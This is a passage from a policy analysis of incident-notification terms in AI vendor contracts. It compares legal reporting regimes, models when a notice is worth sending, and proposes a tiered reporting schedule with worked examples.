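If the vendor sees someone exploiting the flaw before the repair, most of the reason for secrecy is gone, and it should tell every customer what to block. Otherwise it can wait to explain the flaw until 22 March, when the repair is due. It should explain the flaw even if the repair works, because customers may need to search the spreadsheets they received before that date for hidden instructions.

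## How the cases compare, with a worked reporting schedule

A contract between an AI vendor and its business customers could borrow from any of the rules and practices in this table. The first ten rows cover notice to a customer, and the rest cover notice to affected outsiders or government bodies.

| Rule or practice | Who must be told | Trigger | Threshold | Clock start | First deadline | Failed events |
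|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's addendum | Customer | Breach of Anthropic's security | Any personal data affected | Awareness | 48 hours | Excluded |
| OpenAI's addendum | Customer | Personal data breach | Any personal data affected | Awareness | No number | Excluded |
| OpenAI's supplier terms | OpenAI | Security incident | Suspicion | Awareness | 48 hours | Threats and vulnerabilities included |
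| OpenAI's agent alerts | Customers that set them up | Flag on an agent's action | Possible concern | None stated | None stated | Included if flagged |
| SAFE draft | Exposed customers | Break-in, escape or data access by an AI agent | Credible exposure | Unclear | 72 hours | Some go to the exchange |
| US health law: incidents | Contractor's customer | Attempted or successful intrusion | None | Awareness | Set by contract | Included, often in bulk |
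| US health law: breaches | Contractor's customer | Breach of patient information | Any breach | Actual or constructive knowledge | 60 days | Excluded |
| US bank rule | Affected banks | Disrupted service | Four hours, actual or likely | Determination | As soon as possible | Excluded unless they cause harm |
| Regulation S-P | Investment firm | Access to a customer information system | Any unauthorised access | Awareness | 72 hours | Excluded |
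| Nuclear parts rule | Purchasers | Departure from the contract's requirements | Supplier cannot judge the danger | Supplier's decision that it cannot | 5 working days | Included |
| OpenAI's 2026 notices | Affected outsiders | Activity by its agents | Bypassed controls or reduced availability | None stated | None stated | Sometimes included |
| GDPR, for controllers | Data protection regulator | Personal data breach | Risk to people is not unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours | Excluded |
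| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Serious incident | Death, serious harm, cyber breach or disrupted infrastructure | Awareness of the model's role | 2 to 15 days | Background only |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | Critical safety incident | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Discovery | 15 days (72 hours under New York's RAISE Act) | Mostly excluded |
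| New York finance rule | State regulator | Cybersecurity incident | Likely material harm, among other tests | Determination | 72 hours | Included if serious |
| DORA | Financial regulator | Major incident | Usually two of six tests | Classification | 4 hours | Voluntary |
| Medical device rule | FDA | Death, injury or malfunction | A repeat could kill or seriously injure | Awareness | Usually 30 days | Included |
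| Aviation reporting | NASA | Safety problem | None | Event, or actual or constructive knowledge | 10 days, for protection | Included |

Most of these deadlines run from when the reporting party learns or decides something, so a company that looks less carefully gets more time. Only the health breach rule and the aviation policy also consider when someone should have known. The most common deadline is 72 hours, but it runs from awareness under the GDPR and from a formal determination under New York's finance rule.

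The rules differ most on near misses. Data protection rules exclude them because no one's data has leaked. The medical device and nuclear rules include them because the same fault may be present in other hospitals and power plants. An AI model is more like a medical device, since thousands of customers use the same one. But among the rules that benefit customers, only the nuclear rule and OpenAI's terms for its own suppliers would clearly cover a safeguard that had stopped working without any known harm.

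Nearly all the thresholds measure how bad an event is, and none measures how much a warning would help. A bank gains little from being told about an outage it can already see, but a warning about a stolen key could let it prevent nearly all the damage.

### When a notice is worth sending

A simple rule takes both into account. The vendor should notify a customer when

*p* × *L* × *m* > *c*

where

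- *p* is the chance that the event affects the customer;
- *L* is the customer's loss if it does;
- *m* is the share of that loss that early notice prevents;
- *c* is the cost of handling the notice, for the vendor and the customer together.

Suppose an intruder copied one customer's requests from a folder that held the requests of fifty customers, and the vendor cannot tell from its logs whose were copied. The probability *p* that any given customer was the one affected is 0.02. If the affected customer would lose $1 million and early notice would prevent 30% of that loss, a notice to each customer is worth 0.02 × $1,000,000 × 0.3 = $6,000 on average. Each notice costs $500 to handle, so the vendor should notify all fifty.

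Now suppose the event is a blocked login, with a one-in-a-million chance that the attacker got in anyway. With the other figures unchanged, a notice is worth 0.000001 × $1,000,000 × 0.3 = $0.30, far less than the $500 it costs. The break-even probability is *p* = *c* / (*L* × *m*), which is 1 in 600 here.

The result also depends on what the vendor counts as one event. A notice costs $500. Reporting 200 blocked logins in a month is worth about $60 in total, too little to justify a notice, but reporting 9,000 is worth about $2,700, and one notice can cover them all. The rule therefore supports treating a campaign as a single event.

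The vendor usually knows more about *p*, and the customer knows more about *L* and *m*. The theft from the shared folder would justify spending up to $6,000 to notify a customer with $1 million at stake, but only $60 for one with $10,000 at stake. The vendor could ask customers in the contract to state roughly how much they have at risk, and use a default figure for those that don't.

A vendor acting in its own interest will also send too few notices, because it bears part of *c* and the embarrassment, while the customer bears most of *L*. Anthropic's standard terms cap most liability at a year's fees. If a customer pays $20,000 a year, the vendor could save itself at most 0.02 × $20,000 × 0.3 = $120 by sending the first notice. The contract therefore has to set the triggers in advance instead of letting the vendor decide when to notify.

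### Why a short notice can be better than waiting

When an alert first goes off, the vendor rarely knows *p*. Suppose there is a 90% chance the alert is harmless and a 10% chance it was caused by the theft from the shared folder. Investigators need three days to find out, and by then *m* will have fallen from 0.3 to 0.1 because the thief will have had time to use the data.

| Vendor's choice | Calculation for each customer | Expected net saving |
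|---|---|---|
| Send a full notice now | 10% × $6,000 − $500 | $100 |
| Wait three days and notify only if the theft is real | 10% × ($2,000 − $500) | $150 |
| Send a short notice now for $50, then a full one if the theft is real | 10% × ($6,000 − $500) − $50 | $500 |

The short notice is the best option even though it will probably turn out to be a false alarm. It is better than waiting as long as it costs less than $400. That cost includes any precaution the vendor requests, so the vendor should request something cheap in an early warning, such as replacing a key. If the vendor asked a hospital to switch off its software for three days, waiting would probably be better.

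### Too many warnings

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) examines the effect of excessive warnings in banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. In its model, a bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, but pays nothing for a false alarm. The bank can only report a transaction or not, so it cannot convey how suspicious the transaction looks.

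Suppose, for example, that 1% of transactions are money laundering and the bank's checks give the right answer 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, about 8% of its reports involve laundering. If it reports every transaction, only 1% do, and the government could do as well by picking transactions at random.

The bank will report even a transaction that looks innocent if

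chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing a report

In the example, a transaction that looks innocent has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering. If the government would uncover 5% of unreported laundering and each report costs $100, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million. This resembles the rule for vendors, except that the bank weighs its own fine rather than the harm a report would prevent.

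In Takáts's model, raising the fine first increases successful prosecutions, but beyond a certain point the number falls back to where it started. US data fit this pattern. The number of reports banks filed rose steeply from 1996, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Fines rose too, but the agency that collects the reports did not levy its first until 2002. Earlier penalties or something else must therefore explain why prosecutions began to fall.

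Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, including more high-quality ones, mainly when the authorities followed the inspection with some action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. The study therefore does not show that very large fines are safe. The result fits the first part of Takáts's curve, where more pressure still helps.

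AI vendors' contracts are probably on that part of the curve too, because the penalties for a missed notice are small. A customer that negotiates a heavy penalty should also give the vendor some reason not to report everything. Takáts suggests a fee for each report, but a fee could discourage a warning the customer needs. It would be better to let the vendor say how serious an event looks, which a bank in the model cannot do. Tiered triggers allow this, provided that the vendor does not put everything in the top tier. The contract could require the vendor to publish how many of its urgent notices proved unfounded.

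### Do deadlines make notices faster?

US state data breach laws are a natural comparison because some set a deadline in days for notifying people, while others require notice only "without unreasonable delay". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) counts 20 states with a numeric deadline. California recently joined them with a 30-day limit.

The difference between fixed and vague deadlines may matter less than one would expect. IAPP's *Are organizations compliant with data breach notification timeframes*, published after eight states changed their deadlines in 2018, reports that most organisations notified people at about the same speed in both kinds of state. Another 11% were slower where the law was vague, and 16% were faster there. The figures come from customers of RADAR, which sells software for managing breach notices and supplied the article. Organisations that buy such software are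 probably more careful than average, so a fixed deadline might have more effect on others.

A deadline can also tempt a company to misstate when it discovered an incident. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, studied 250 incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They could not observe the true discovery dates, so they looked at when insiders sold shares. Sales rose sharply in the ten days before the reported discovery date and then returned to normal, which suggests that some managers already knew about the incidents. About 24% of the incidents had these extra insider sales.

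Signs of misreporting were more common for severe incidents and for companies facing a deadline, and less common at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. Suspect companies also tended to disclose near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail. This evidence is indirect, since insiders can sell shares for other reasons, but it is a good reason not to rely on a discovery date that only the vendor can check.

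Another study found that companies time their breach announcements to attract less attention. Study co-author Jens Foerderer recommends cutting 30-day deadlines to three days, according to INFORMS's *Firms Time Announcements of Data Breaches to Bury the Bad News*. A shorter deadline would give companies fewer days to choose from, but if Lin and She are right, it would also tempt them more to move the discovery date. A contract with a short deadline should therefore require the vendor to state when its first alert went off and to keep the log as proof.

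### Two research proposals

Two 2025 studies propose ways to design AI incident reporting. Neither is mainly about customers, but a contract could use ideas from both.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, for instance because it cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

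The proposal borrows from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Its main advantage is that the developer has to state in advance what it believes about its model, so an event can count as an incident before anyone is hurt. But a developer that writes vague claims will have few incidents, and because the proposal sets no minimum for "weakens", a slightly worse test result could require an urgent report.

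A customer could ask for a smaller version of the same document. The vendor might state in it that it stores customers' keys separately from their requests. If an engineer then found keys among the requests, the vendor would have to tell the customer. For claims about a filter, the vendor and customer would need to agree on a minimum score, like the service levels suggested for banks.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine US industries, including rail, pesticides and dams. It describes a reporting system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The study covers harm to people's safety and rights but excludes security incidents.

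Wei and Heim identify two possible goals for incident reporting, learning from incidents and holding companies accountable. They found that few reporting systems pursue both, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes, and they suggest a separate system for each. A customer notice has a third goal, letting the recipient limit its own losses, but the same advice applies. The contract could therefore adopt Anthropic's clause that a notice is not an admission of fault and leave any claim for compensation to a later document.

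They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. In a study they cite, aviation authorities learned of an estimated 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff provided 7%. That supports asking customers to report their own near misses to the vendor.

### An illustrative schedule

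The following schedule illustrates what a vendor contract could contain. No vendor is known to offer it, and the parties would need to adjust the numbers.

| Tier | Trigger | Clock start | First notice | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate danger | Someone is misusing the customer's key or account, or the vendor's agent is acting without permission in the customer's systems or with its data | First alert that identifies the customer | As soon as possible, and within 4 hours | Daily until the danger ends; full account within 30 days after that |
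| 2. Possible exposure | Specific evidence that someone could have reached the customer's confidential data or keys; a campaign against its accounts; or a named safeguard that has been off for four hours | When the vendor's staff reasonably believe that this has happened | 24 hours | Every three days until the investigation ends; full account within 30 days after that |
| 3. Known weakness | A flaw, or performance below a level stated in the contract, with no known harm | When any employee learns of it | 5 working days | Every 30 days until the repair, and once when it is complete |
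| 4. Routine events | Failed attempts on the customer's accounts, and near misses that need no action | End of the month | 10 days | Next monthly summary |

If all three suppliers ahead of the hospital accepted the 24-hour limit in Tier 2, the hospital's regulator would learn of the incident within six days, instead of the nine that 48-hour limits allow.

An event can move between tiers as the vendor learns more. Every notice would state when the first alert went off, how many events the notice covers, and whether the vendor has confirmed the danger or only suspects it. The exceptions suggested for misuse notices would apply too: a legal ban, a police request with an end date, or recorded evidence against the customer. Outages would fall under the service-level clause, where the four-hour test from the US bank rule would fit well.

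### Four events under the schedule

Suppose the vendor in the hospital example has promised this schedule to the hospital's software supplier.

| Tier | Event | Clock starts | First notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thief uses the supplier's key to write malware | Tuesday 6 April 2027, 10 am | Tuesday 6 April, 2 pm |
| 2 | An intruder copies one customer's requests from a folder that holds those of fifty | Wednesday 7 April, 3 pm | Thursday 8 April, 3 pm |
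| 3 | Tests find 20 invented lab results in 8,000 patient summaries; the contract allows 8 | Friday 9 April | Friday 16 April |
| 4 | The vendor blocks 240 logins on the supplier's accounts during April | Friday 30 April | Monday 10 May |

In the stolen-key case, the vendor should email the supplier automatically when it blocks the key, because four hours is too long to wait when a thief may still be in the supplier's systems. The vendor would object that it needs more than four hours to establish whether the supplier wrote the malware itself, but once the key is blocked, even a guilty customer would learn almost nothing new from a notice. The four-hour deadline should be for cases that staff have to interpret, such as an agent's odd behaviour.

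In the shared-folder case, the vendor should notify all 50 customers if each has $1 million at risk, even though people will complain that the theft did not affect 49 of them. The notices cost $500 each, or $25,000 in total, and save an expected $300,000. The answer would change if each customer spent more than $6,000 responding, which is a reason to suggest cheap checks first.

The supplier worries that this tier lets the vendor gain time by being slow to "believe" the evidence. Stating the time of the first alert exposes such a delay but doesn't prevent it. An early warning could also pressure the supplier to report to its own customers before it knows the facts. EU regulators allow a short investigation after a first alarm, so it matters that the notice distinguishes a suspected theft from a confirmed one.

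Tier 3 is likely to cause the most disputes. A vendor can fairly say that all models sometimes invent facts and that small tests give unreliable results. If the true rate were exactly the permitted one in 1,000, a test of 400 summaries would still have about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Twenty errors in 8,000 summaries are much harder to attribute to chance, so the contract should specify the size of the test as well as the permitted rate.

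For the supplier, five working days is a long time to use a faulty model. If its software writes 2,000 summaries a day, about 35 of those written between 9 and 16 April will contain an invented result. A customer that has told the vendor about a medical use could reasonably ask it to move this kind of defect to Tier 2. The vendor might charge more for that, since it would have to track what each customer uses the model for.

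The blocked logins matter least. The vendor may doubt that anyone will read the summary, but software could produce it cheaply. The supplier would object to the delay, which could exceed five weeks. The contract could solve this by moving failed logins to Tier 2 once they reach ten times the usual monthly number, or 2,000 attempts for the supplier, which normally sees about 200. At $0.30 each, 2,000 attempts come to $600, just over the cost of a notice.

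### Customers with several clocks

A customer that receives one of these notices may have to write several reports of its own. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) summarises a September 2023 study by the US Department of Homeland Security of how federal rules overlap. The department counted 45 federal reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies, and seven more that were new or about to change. Some nuclear operators had between one and eight hours to report, while privacy rules allowed between a week and two months. The rules also differed on what counted as an incident and when the reporting period began.

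The department recommended a standard 72-hour deadline for most incidents, counted from when a company "reasonably believes that a reportable cyber incident has occurred". Companies would have to report incidents still under investigation and could add details later. Agencies would use a common form with extra sections for their own needs. They could set shorter deadlines for threats to public safety and longer ones for some data breaches, and might exclude stolen data that was properly encrypted.

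These recommendations concern reports to government, but most of them also work in a vendor contract. The Tier 2 clock also starts at reasonable belief, because that is more objective than a formal determination.

Congress had already chosen this starting point for the deadline in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* requires a covered organisation to report a covered incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

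Neither duty is in force yet, because CISA has not published the final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the agency missed its September target, sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting as of 11 November. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

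CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including health care, finance and information technology, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many AI vendors have customers in those sectors. National Law Review lists a significant compromise of a third party among the factors that can make an incident reportable, so a break-in at an AI vendor might count. A failed attack probably would not count, because the incident must "actually" jeopardise a system or its information.

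CIRCIA would add a deadline for some companies without removing their existing ones. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors with security clearance must also report to the Department of War within 72 hours, and that listed companies must report to the SEC within four days of a determination. Lin and She specify that these are business days, counted from when the company decides the incident is material.

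Suppose one of the fifty customers in the Tier 2 example is a listed defence contractor, and CIRCIA's rule is in force by then. The vendor's notice arrives on Thursday 8 April at 3 pm. By 9 am on Friday, the contractor reasonably believes it has had a covered incident, and on Tuesday it decides the incident is material.

| Report | Clock start | Due |
|---|---|---|
| To the Department of War | Thursday 3 pm, if the vendor's notice starts the clock | Sunday 11 April, 3 pm |
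| To CISA | Friday 9 am | Monday 12 April, 9 am |
| To investors, through the SEC | Tuesday 13 April | Monday 19 April |

The contractor might be able to skip the report to CISA. National Law Review describes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also said "a lot of attention" went into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). How much duplicate reporting this removes will depend on the rule's final text and on which agencies sign agreements.

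A customer can use its shortest legal deadline to decide how soon it needs notice from the vendor. If that deadline may start when the vendor learns of the incident, as it sometimes does under US health law, the customer should first subtract the time it needs to investigate and write its own report.

The vendor can also save its customers work by sending all of them the same basic facts: when the incident and the first alert occurred, which systems and kinds of data were involved, whether the data was encrypted, and whom to call. A customer that signs a contract before CISA publishes its final rule should ask for any further facts that a reporting law requires, because that rule may require details that the 2024 proposal did not.
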